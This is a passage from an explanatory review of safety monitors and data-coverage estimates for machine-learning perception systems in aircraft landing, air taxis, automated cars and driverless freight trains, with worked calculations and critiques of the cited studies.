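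Dario and colleagues score the monitors with three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simplified form they use, with error rate p, miss rate m and false alarm rate a, these are

- safety gain = p(1 − m), the share of all images that are errors the monitor catches
- residual hazard = pm, the share that are errors it lets through
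- availability cost = (1 − p)a, the share that are correct outputs it rejects

All three are shares of all images, so an availability cost of 31% means a false alarm rate above 31%. The table gives the results on the ordinary test images. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | All images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
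|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the share of images with an undetected error, from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they rejected 41% of all images, including 39% of those the network had handled correctly. Most of the improvement came from the number of rejections, since rejecting 41% of the images at random would have reduced the share by 8.2 percentage points, compared with the monitors' 9.7. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted.

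The OMS monitor did best by this standard. About 38% of the images it rejected were errors, nearly twice the overall rate, compared with 22% for each of the other two. It still missed four errors in five. One reason may be that it checks the boxes the network draws, so it can't check an image with no box. The published precision (86.9% of boxes correct) and recall (78.1% of runways found) imply that at least 10% of the images had no box. Every test image contains a runway, so these were all errors. That would mean the monitor could not have caught about half of the errors. The estimate is rough, because the same recall implies an overall error rate of at least 21.9%, slightly above the published 20.2%.

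Dario and colleagues regard the three monitors as complementary because their combined gain of 9.7 percentage points nearly matches the sum of their individual gains, 12.7 points. Three monitors with the same individual gains that caught errors independently would reach 10.2 points together. The results therefore support the view that the monitors catch largely different errors, but no more so than if their alarms were unrelated.

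The ODD monitor scores poorly partly because its job is to keep the network from working outside its intended conditions, whether or not the network would have been right there. The network's error rate was only slightly higher outside the cone (22.4%) than inside it (19.6%), although all its training images came from inside.

Scores for single images can also make a monitor look better than it is in use. Guerin and colleagues showed this with a simulated car that braked for pedestrians and stopped permanently at the first alarm. The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and rejected correct outputs in only 6.5% of frames. But when the car drove with it, the monitor prevented half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm ended the trip. A landing approach also consists of many images, so how much a runway monitor's false alarms disrupt landings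 depends on what the aircraft does after an alarm.

False alarms can be dangerous too. In another of their experiments, a drone had to choose an emergency landing spot from a camera image, and a monitor could veto its choices. The monitor caught about 80% of the dangerous spots, but it reduced the hazard where the drone finally landed by only about a third, because vetoing a good spot sometimes left only worse ones. An aircraft that abandons a landing because of a false alarm is also left with worse options if it is short of fuel or the weather is worsening.

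### Brightness, blur, fog and noise

Dario and colleagues then altered the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, and left the flight data unchanged. The ODD monitor could not react to these changes, so they tested only the other two. The table shows some of the results for both monitors together.

| Alteration | Error rate without monitors | Residual hazard | All images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
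|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28.1% | 3.3% | 84% | 20% |
| Brightness, large | 60.5% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Defocus blur, small | 24.6% | 14.1% | 42% | 24% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Fog, small | 24.2% | 12.6% | 47% | 24% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 5.0% | 81% | 27% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 27.5% | 33% | 41% |
| Frosted blur, large | 40.7% | 10.1% | 77% | 43% |

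Under the largest brightness change, every image was rejected, so no error got through and the residual hazard was the same as with no camera at all. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare in practice. That is reasonable for an image so bright that the network is usually wrong, but harder to defend for the mildest level of random pixel noise, where the network was right on 68% of the images and the OOD monitor rejected practically all of them.

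By contrast, medium frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, almost doubled the network's error rate. The OOD monitor still rejected only 19.4% of the blurred images, about the same as the 19.1% it rejected without blur, presumably because the blur left the four properties within their usual ranges. Adding the OMS monitor helped little, and 71% of the errors passed. The accepted images had a slightly higher error rate than the whole set, so the monitors did a little worse than rejecting images at random.

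For most alterations in the table, the error rate among accepted images was close to the rate without monitors. The OOD monitor rejected more images when a set was unusual, but it was poor at identifying those on which the network failed.

A limit on residual hazard therefore needs to be paired with a limit on rejections. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, set both for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. For example, they require a risk of at most 15%, based on the overlap between predicted and true areas, and predictions for at least half of the pixels. If some threshold meets both requirements on a dataset, they count that dataset as familiar. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of their own system is still too low for safety-critical use.

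### How well the images cover the stated conditions

The original dataset did not match the ODD. It is meant for training networks for landing, but only 7,868 of its 12,212 training images (64%) were inside the landing cone. Dario and colleagues removed the images outside the cone, but this cannot add conditions inside the ODD that the data lacks.

The OOD monitor's alarms give some evidence that such conditions exist. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example threshold. If the monitor cuts off 1% of training images for each of the four properties, it should reject at most 4% of new images from the same distribution, or 8% if it cuts off 1% at both ends. It rejected 19.1% of the ordinary test images.

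Images from outside the cone do not explain the difference. The ODD monitor alone rejected 20.5% of the test images, and the ODD and OOD monitors together rejected 34.9%. The OOD monitor therefore rejected 18% of the images inside the cone, or 14.4% of all test images. Each threshold would have to cut off at least 4.5% of the training images for the thresholds alone to produce this rate. A badly fitting beta curve could explain part of the excess.

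A more likely explanation is that the 79 test runways look different from the 22 training runways. The training set has almost 300 images per runway, but images of one runway share the same surface, surroundings and colours. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway on the same side of the split between training and validation for this reason. For properties that vary mainly from place to place, the training set is closer to 22 examples than to 6,410. A type that accounts for 5% of runways worldwide has a 32% chance of being absent from 22 runways chosen at random.

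The alarms therefore suggest a gap in coverage, but the gap had little effect on the network. The network was wrong on about 21% of the images that the OOD monitor rejected and 20% of those it accepted. The reverse can also happen. Frosted blur barely changed the four properties but made errors much more common. A low alarm rate would therefore have been weak evidence that the training data covers the ODD.

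The experiment also did not test images from real cameras. *Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD)*, the public dataset it used, includes more than 1,800 annotated pictures from real landings, but Dario and colleagues left them out because they had trained the network only on synthetic images. Their error rates therefore describe only rendered views of airports in good light.

### Checking a runway against its known shape

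Runways have an advantage over pedestrians in that their exact dimensions are on record. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use this to check a network that locates the runway's four corners, also on images from LARD. The network gives each corner's position in the image and a standard deviation for its likely error. The monitor then takes three steps:

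1. It calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners.
2. It calculates where the corners of the real runway would appear from there.
3. It compares these points with the network's corners and rejects the output if the differences are too large for the stated standard deviations.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for the check. If the errors follow the stated Gaussian distributions, the sum of the squared differences, each divided by its variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. This sum exceeds t with probability e^(−t/2), so a false alarm rate of 1% needs a threshold of about 9.2.

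The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to find faulty signals. Valentin and colleagues tested it on a typical failure, in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits the resulting runway shape, and the scores for these artificial errors were clearly separate from those for ordinary outputs.

The check depends on the network's standard deviations. Valentin and colleagues found that theirs would need to be about 20% larger. Without this correction, an intended false alarm rate of 1% would become about 4%. They also split their images at random, so the same runway can appear in both training and validation. The calibration may therefore be worse at a new airport.

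More seriously, the monitor can detect only errors that distort the runway's shape. If the network shifts all four corners together, they may perfectly fit a different aircraft position, and the monitor will accept that wrong position. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that detection is impossible when the corner errors are perfectly correlated. Comparing the result with satellite navigation would catch some of these errors, but a camera is most useful when that signal is unavailable.

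### Flight tests with an air taxi's camera

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested ODD monitoring in flight. Their example is an air taxi that must not land while anyone is on the landing pad. A network processes images from a downward-facing camera to detect people. In October 2022, they flew a six-rotor drone at Cochstedt airport in Germany to stand in for the air taxi and used mannequins as the people.

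The ODD monitor has four parts, one for each of the conditions that they expected to affect the images:

- height, from 20 to 50 metres, because people look smaller from higher up
- speed, up to 10 metres per second, because fast flight blurs the picture
- camera angle, within 10° of vertical, because people look different from the side
- location, inside virtual fences around parts of the airfield, where the background is uniform

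They based these limits on the available training data and their engineering judgement. Satellite navigation doesn't give height above the ground directly, so the monitor subtracts the map's terrain height. A separate OOD monitor calculates the four image properties. The system treats the network's output as trustworthy only if both monitors accept the image.

The drone recorded 6,993 images over twelve flights, and Torens and colleagues labelled a random sample of 587. Across all flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. Inside the ODD, these figures rose to 96% and 87%. Unlike the runway cone, these limits separate conditions where the network works well from conditions where it does not. However, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, and a miss could let an air taxi land on someone. The drone could hover and take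 more pictures, but a mannequin missed in one frame may be just as hard to detect in the next.

The tests do not show that the limits are in the right place. Most flights outside the ODD went well beyond it, and each condition had very few flights. One flight was at a height of 80 metres, and two had the camera tilted by 45°, one forward and one backward. No flight tested whether the network already fails at 45 metres or still works at 60.

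The evidence from inside the ODD is also limited. Six flights were within its limits on height, speed and camera angle, but one had no mannequins, one ended after two minutes because of a power problem, and one had tape over the lens. That leaves three complete flights with mannequins and a clear lens, all in one week on one airfield. A problem that occurred on none of the three could still affect up to 63% of such flights, at 95% confidence. The hundreds of labelled images add little evidence because they show the same mannequins in two arrangements.

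Torens and colleagues put three layers of transparent tape over the lens for one flight to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed about the same, but the edge value never rose above 0.01, while on the comparison flights it never fell below 0.1. A threshold between these values would have caught every blurred image. Milder blur would presumably produce edge values between those of the taped flight and the comparison flights, so this test is weak evidence that the threshold would catch a thin film of dirt. The runway experiment used the same edge measure, which barely detected medium frosted blur.

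In these tests the monitors were not connected to the autopilot. In the planned system, a warning light comes on when the monitor filters out images. The pilot, who always sees the camera picture, then decides what to do. A false alarm is safe only while the aircraft can still hover, divert or get help from a person. European aviation guidance already calls for such monitoring, and Torens and colleagues use their tests to illustrate some of its requirements.

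An ODD of "runways with distinctive markings" includes thousands of places that appear in no dataset. The virtual fences could make coverage easier by limiting operation to a small area whose backgrounds engineers can record directly. The engineers would still need recordings in different seasons, light and weather, with people in different clothes and positions. Each new landing pad outside the fence would need its own recordings and tests.

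## Estimating how much of normal operation the data never showed

Engineers cannot record every condition, but they might be able to estimate how much they have missed. The missing mass of a dataset is the total probability of the conditions it does not contain. If the developers of the pedestrian camera sort their recorded trips into kinds, such as "dusk, rain, city street", the missing mass is the chance that the next trip is of a kind they have never recorded. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates how likely a system is to meet conditions for which it has little or no data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) instead counts how many of the possible combinations of conditions the data contains.

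### Conditions seen exactly once

I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012). Good and Turing's estimate uses the kinds of item that occur exactly once in the sample.

Suppose the developers have recorded 10,000 trips, and 40 kinds of condition occurred on exactly one trip each. If they set aside each trip in turn and checked whether its kind occurred among the other 9,999, they would find no match for 40 trips, or 0.4%. The next trip has about the same chance of being of a kind they haven't recorded.

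The algebra confirms this. If kind j has probability pⱼ and the n trips are independent, then

- expected missing mass after n trips = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ
- expected number of kinds seen once = Σ n pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing the second line by n gives the expected missing mass after n − 1 trips. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. On average, this estimate is too high by less than 1/n, which is 0.01 percentage points in this example.

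The developers don't need to know which kinds are missing or how many there are, but they do need independent trips from the same population as future trips. If they recorded only in summer, winter coats would never appear in the data, and the estimate would not reflect them. Counting frames instead of trips would make the missing mass seem almost zero, because a hailstorm on a single trip fills thousands of frames and hardly any condition would occur exactly once. *Just Wing It* (2024) notes that when each observation depends on the one before, the known guarantees for Good–Turing hold only under restrictive conditions.

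### How large the missing mass could be

The 0.4% is an estimate, and a safety argument needs an upper limit. Bubeck and colleagues give one that holds for any distribution of kinds. With probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ f₁/n + (1 + √2) √[ln(4/δ)/n]

At 95% confidence, the second term is 5.1 percentage points for 10,000 trips, so the missing mass could be as high as 5.5%. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, derive a limit that also uses K, the number of different kinds in the data:

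missing mass ≤ f₁/n + {√[6K ln(4/δ)] + 5 ln(4/δ)}/n

With 200 kinds, this gives 1.3%. Strictly, the bound applies when the number of trips is random, as when a fleet records for a fixed period. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) describes the result as the best earlier bound of this type, although it is too loose in some situations.

These figures are far from the rates a car must meet. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) uses one critical mishap per 100 million miles as an example. If trips average 10 miles, that is one mishap in 10 million trips. The last column below shows how safe the car would have to be on trips of unrecorded kinds to meet this rate, even if it had no mishaps on other trips.

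| Basis | Missing mass | Critical mishaps allowed on trips of unrecorded kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.4% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Limit using the number of kinds | 1.3% | about 1 in 134,000 |
| Limit for any distribution | 5.5% | about 1 in 545,000 |

The recordings contain no such trips, so they cannot show that the car meets any of these requirements. The alternative is to assume that the car fails on every such trip, as Kläs and colleagues did for use outside the intended conditions. The missing mass itself would then have to be below 1 in 10 million. Even if there were still only 200 kinds and each had occurred at least twice, the second formula would require about 940 million trips.

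Better estimators offer limited help. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives an estimator with far less bias than Good–Turing, but with 10,000 trips Good–Turing's bias is already negligible compared with the random variation. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can reach every desired relative accuracy for all distributions, but the relative error used in the proof is only 0.01%, which would hardly matter to an engineer. It matters more in practice that Good–Turing can fail badly when the probabilities of the kinds fall off quickly. Ben-Hamou and colleagues point out that the data may then contain no kinds seen exactly once, even though some kinds are missing. The estimate is more reliable when there are very many rare kinds.

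### Blind-spot mass

A condition that occurred on only one trip no longer counts as missing, but one trip provides too little data to train or test a network on that condition. Pal and colleagues therefore set a threshold τ and define the blind-spot mass B(τ) as the total probability of all conditions with fewer than τ examples. At τ = 1, this is the missing mass.

The Good–Turing method extends to higher thresholds. The total probability of the kinds seen exactly r times is about (r + 1)fᵣ₊₁/n, where fᵣ₊₁ is the number of kinds seen r + 1 times. Adding these up gives

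B(τ) ≈ (f₁ + 2f₂ + … + τf_τ)/n

Suppose that in the 10,000 trips, 40 kinds of trip occurred once, 25 twice, 15 three times, 10 four times and 8 five times. For τ = 5, the sum is 40 + 50 + 45 + 40 + 40 = 215, so about 2.15% of future trips would be of a kind with fewer than five examples in the data.

A simpler method treats each kind's share of the recorded trips as its true probability. It omits the last term and gives 1.75%. The difference matters most at τ = 1, where the simpler method always gives zero because a kind absent from the recorded trips has a recorded share of zero. Pal and colleagues present blind-spot mass as a Good–Turing estimate, but they used the simpler method in their experiments. Their results therefore measure how thinly the data is spread over the kinds it contains and do not estimate the missing mass.

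They tested the measure on motion data from wearable sensors, which a network uses to recognise activities such as walking or falling. One dataset had 1,674 five-second windows. When they divided the activities finely by sensor angle and intensity of movement, 94.9% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five windows. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and concluded that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

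The match is weak evidence for this, because both figures depend on how finely the researchers divided the data. In the hospital data, 261 of 275 admissions (94.9%) had a diagnosis code that occurred fewer than five times, which is unsurprising with so few admissions and so many possible codes. In the motion data, the five activities whose counts are published had between 122 and 307 windows each, so none of them would have counted as poorly covered at τ = 5 without the finer division.

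A second motion dataset, with 14 activities, shows the effect of dividing the same data more finely. Dividing the activities by six ranges of sensor tilt produced 44 observed combinations, and adding three levels of intensity produced 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time. The finest division allows 252 combinations, so 174 never occurred and were counted as having zero probability. Some may be physically impossible, but the data cannot show which. The windows were also far from independent, because successive ones overlapped by half and all the data came from only two people.

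Pal and colleagues connect blind-spot mass to accuracy with the formula

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered kinds + B × accuracy on poorly covered kinds

If B is 2.15%, and the network is right on 99% of well-covered cases and 60% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 98.2%. The formula always holds, but they also call it a ceiling on accuracy, which is true only if the network does badly on rare kinds. A network can be right about a pedestrian in a costume it has never seen. Accuracy on kinds that never occurred is unknown, so the formula can't be used to calculate a failure rate from missing mass.

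They also describe a version that weights each kind by the harm a mistake would cause. In their example, falls have a weight of 1 and walking 0.2. This would help developers decide what to record next, since a rare condition with severe consequences may deserve more data than a common harmless one.

### Counting combinations of conditions

Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, measure coverage without using probabilities. They divide each condition in the ODD into ranges and require data for every combination of ranges, however unlikely. They developed the method because European aviation guidance asks for complete coverage of the ODD without specifying how to measure it.

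The case study is VerticalCAS, a network that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It takes only five numbers as input, so its operating conditions are much easier to list than those of a system that uses camera images.

| Input | Values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
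| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine options | 9 |

This gives 55,296,000 combinations, which the method reduces in stages. Engineers can first merge related conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain, but VerticalCAS has too few inputs to need this. They then look for physical relationships between the inputs and remove combinations that cannot become dangerous.

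For VerticalCAS, the largest reduction came from treating the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed as fixed, which left 192,000 combinations. Two physical rules then removed 60% of those, leaving 76,416. The first rule excludes combinations in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to collide in the time left. At 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft covers 533 feet in ten seconds. A near collision means a vertical distance of less than 100 feet, so with ten seconds left, a height difference of more than 633 feet is safe. The second rule excludes combinations in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

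Stefani and colleagues checked these against 1.97 million data points from earlier simulations. The data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the remaining 76,416 (2.62%). They had expected low figures because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The method also lists every combination without data, so engineers can simulate those next. This is an advantage over blind-spot mass, which cannot identify conditions that nobody has thought of. The method is harder to use with a camera, because engineers can set an aircraft's height in a simulator more easily than they can produce realistic images of every street.

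They call the reduction conservative and say it keeps every combination relevant to safety. This holds only while the other aircraft flies level, as it did in all the simulations. If it descends faster than an aircraft below it, the two get closer even though they count as moving apart under the second rule. The data covers at most about 0.1% of the original 55,296,000 combinations.

A combination of input ranges counts as covered once it contains a single data point, even if the network's advice there was wrong. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. The coverage percentage also depends on how wide the ranges are. If each input had only one range, a single data point would give 100% coverage, and narrower ranges would generally lower the percentage for the same data.

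Even data that covers every combination may not contain them in realistic proportions. A second paper by the same researchers, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), addresses this. For each condition, engineers choose a target distribution, preferably from real operation, and compare the data with it. The chi-squared test, a standard method for this, proved unsuitable for large datasets because it flags even trivial differences as significant. If the target is an even split and the data is split 50.2% to 49.8%, the test finds no significant difference in 10,000 data points but a highly significant one in 1.97 million.

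They prefer measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which do not grow with the amount of data, and suggest that a value below 0.05 is strong evidence of representative data. Data can score well on this scale even when a condition is missing. If fog makes up 0.4% of the target and the data contains none, the divergence is only about 0.03, which is in the best category.

### Pairs of values and missing attributes

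Covering every combination of attribute values quickly becomes impossible as the number of attributes grows. An ODD with ten attributes and five values each has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Engineers often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every value of each attribute to occur at least once with every value of each other attribute. Ten attributes form 45 pairs with 25 value combinations each, or 1,125 in total. Each trip covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen trips can reach 100% pairwise coverage while containing about 0.0005% of the full combinations.

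Pairwise coverage is useful if failures depend on one or two attributes at a time, such as rain at night, but some situations depend on three or more. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign. Recordings could contain people with poles, poles with stop signs, and people near stop signs, and still lack a worker holding a stop sign on a pole.

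Neither count includes an attribute that nobody listed. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses "novelty" for data that seems to lie inside the ODD but would lie outside it if the description included a missing parameter. In its example of an incomplete description, an ODD for take-off might limit speed to 0.4 times the speed of sound. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed this, and engineers who had not considered aircraft weight might discover the problem only in operation.

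In the example with ten attributes, the developers of the pedestrian camera might have overlooked the season. Suppose they add it as an eleventh attribute with five values, and all their recordings have the value "summer".

| | All combinations | Pairs of values |
|---|---|---|
| Number with ten attributes | 9,765,625 | 1,125 |
| Number with eleven attributes | 48,828,125 | 1,375 |
| Coverage that was 100% with ten attributes | 20% | 85% |

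Both measures could have been 100% before the season was added. The missing mass has the same weakness, because a winter trip counts as a known kind if the definition of a kind leaves out the season.

### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that developers may never find enough of the rare conditions that make automated cars fail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, there are so many different kinds of rare event that together they make up a substantial share of the risk. Koopman illustrated this in 2018 with two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. After a billion miles of testing, the developers fix every problem they have seen. The last two rows of the table apply the Good–Turing estimate to this example.

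| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds found in testing | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | very many | 1.01 million |
| Kinds seen exactly once | practically none | about 990 |
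| Estimated share of future surprises of an unseen kind | close to 0% | 99% |

For the second car, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand fixes bring almost no improvement. If developers count only the surprises, the test results before the fixes look the same for both cars. If they also record how often each kind of surprise recurs, they can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell which car they have. To do this, they need a consistent way to decide whether two surprises are of the same kind, which is as difficult as dividing up the ODD.

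The argument assumes that the tail is this heavy, though Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of the 2018 slides. It also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that this is typical, because a world with many attributes has exponentially many unusual combinations and fixing one does not fix the others. But a network trained on one hand-held stop sign may well learn to recognise others. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from recorded events to whole classes of unusual situations will help, but doubts that driving, failing and fixing will be enough.

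Experience since then gives the argument some support. Koopman writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found there are too many rare cases to catch them all. Retraining may not fix even a known problem. Koopman cites a news report about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

### Searching for triggering conditions

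The usual reply is that developers can search for the causes of surprises instead of waiting for surprises to happen. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 calls a circumstance that can lead to hazardous behaviour a triggering condition. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the standard's process as a loop of analysis, testing, changes to the system and further exploration for unknown unsafe scenarios. The process aims to make encountering such a scenario sufficiently unlikely, but according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard does not specify how unlikely is sufficient.

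Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, tested a search method on lidar recordings, mostly from European motorways:

1. Experts list conditions that might cause the lidar network to miss a vehicle, such as occlusion (another object in the way), reflections and weather, and draw how they influence each other.
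2. A program learns from 80% of the data how likely each outcome is under each set of conditions.
3. It checks the other 20% and flags scenes with too many outcomes that the listed conditions make improbable.
4. Experts look at the flagged scenes, suggest missing conditions, add them to the model and repeat the test.

The program flagged about 3.7% of test scenes, few enough for people to examine. In the test for missed vehicles, the experts saw a possible new condition in 33 of 62 flagged scenes. Traffic density was one of the most common suggestions, and adding it to the model reduced the number of flagged scenes by about 25% for missed vehicles and 50% for occlusion. Adding a condition for whether vehicles were parked or moving made the model worse, so the experts rejected it.

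The method can therefore find attributes that nobody listed, which counting combinations cannot do. But dense traffic is an ordinary condition that was already in the recordings. The method could not find a condition absent from them, and it struggled with city driving, which made up only 0.4% of the data, too little for the experts to decide whether it affects the network. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that even repeated rounds may leave the model incomplete.

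### Learning from cars in operation

Rare conditions missing from every recording will eventually occur once enough cars are on the road. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 million miles of recordings. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, accept that testing alone will leave some uncertainty about safety. They propose that developers test as much as is practical, deploy when they reasonably expect the car to be safe, and use data from operation to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

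Koopman and Wagner are optimistic mainly because near misses are often much more common than accidents. If developers investigate every near miss, they can correct a problem before anyone is hurt, as airlines already do. This is plausible, but Koopman and Wagner present no data on how well it works for automated cars. The car also has to detect the near miss. A perception failure without visible consequences may not appear in the data, as with the pedestrian who steps back onto the pavement.

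Koopman's second imaginary car shows how long learning in operation could take. A fleet of a million such cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would meet about 10,000 surprises in the first year and encounter 9.5% of the 100,000 kinds of surprise. After ten years, that share would reach 63%. Even if every fix worked immediately, the distance between surprises would have risen only from 1 million to 2.7 million miles.

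Robotaxi companies already use another solution, having the car request help from a person. Koopman considers this remote assistance the practical answer to rare conditions and names four requirements. The car has to detect when it needs help, the assistant has to understand the situation, there has to be enough time and control to resolve it, and the company has to keep the assistants' mistakes rare. The first requirement is a monitor's task, which Koopman calls far from solved because networks tend to be overconfident in unusual situations.

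The other requirements can fail too. In January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, drove past a stopped school bus that had its red lights on and stop signs out. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) cites this as an example of an incident triggered by a remote assistant, where the question was whether the stopped vehicle was a school bus with active signals.

Rare conditions can also affect many cars at once. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis stalled and blocked traffic across the city, according to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*. A company that staffs for the average number of requests would have too few assistants on such a day.

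## The failure-rate calculation for an obstacle detector on freight trains

Developers can rarely record enough data to show that a single detector meets the failure rate a safety standard requires. They can instead combine several detectors that each fail fairly often, and stop the vehicle if any of them reports danger. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) apply this idea to driverless freight trains. By their calculation, six camera channels that each miss one obstacle in 25 would all miss the same obstacle only about once in three billion hours. They conclude that such a detector deserves high confidence and can already be certified, even if it uses only cameras. Their paper gives the most complete worked argument that a railway could certify a detector built partly from neural networks.

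### Why freight trains are a favourable case

Driverless metros have run for decades on tracks that the public cannot enter, but a freight train on the open network can meet people, fallen trees or a car stuck on a level crossing. The signalling system keeps other trains off the train's route, so the detector only has to find unexpected objects. Conventional software controls the brakes, and engineers can certify that software under existing railway standards.

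The assessment covers speeds up to 120 km/h, because nobody has published reliable failure figures for camera detectors on faster trains. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) extend this work in a later technical report, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Because such figures are missing, they consider driverless high-speed passenger trains impossible to assure at present.

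The dangerous event is that the detector reports a clear track when an obstacle is there. Gleirscher and colleagues set its tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable frequency, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in about 1,100 years of continuous running. This corresponds to the second strictest of the railways' four safety integrity levels. They consider this level strict enough because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. Two earlier risk studies support the figure, but the railway standards do not yet set a rate for driverless trains.

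### From one channel to six

The basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. A neural network interprets the images in one channel, and conventional image-processing software does so in the other. The assessment has five steps:

1. A fault tree lists the ways a module could miss an obstacle. Both channels might miss it, or one might report it and the voter, the component that combines their results, might fail to pass the report on.
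2. Statistical tests estimate how often each channel misses an obstacle. The calculation uses 4% for both. From published results, Gleirscher and colleagues judged in 2023 that neither kind of channel could get below 2%.
3. A further test checks whether the two channels are independent. If they are, the probability that both miss the same obstacle is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
4. A Markov model, which describes how a system moves between states at given rates, adds sensor, communication and voter faults. These make almost no difference, so the module's miss probability stays at 0.0016. The model assumes that an obstacle or a badly degraded image appears twice a day, which gives 2/24 × 0.0016, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ here, but the slip does not affect the final result.)
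5. Three modules with different software and differently trained networks feed a second voter. The hazard rate becomes 2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 290 times lower than the tolerable rate.

The voting rules matter as much as the number of channels. The first voter is "two-out-of-two", meaning a module reports a clear track only if both its channels do. The second is "three-out-of-three", meaning the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track, so any one of the six channels can stop the train.

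The table compares this design with simpler ones, assuming that all channels fail independently. The last column also assumes that each channel reports an obstacle in 4% of images of a clear track, as in an example by Peleska and colleagues.

| Design | Obstacles missed | Hazard rate per hour | Clear images that cause an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 25 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 4% |
| One module | 1 in 625 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8% |
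| Three modules, majority decides | 1 in 130,000 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2% |
| Three modules, any one stops the train | 1 in 244 million | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 22% |

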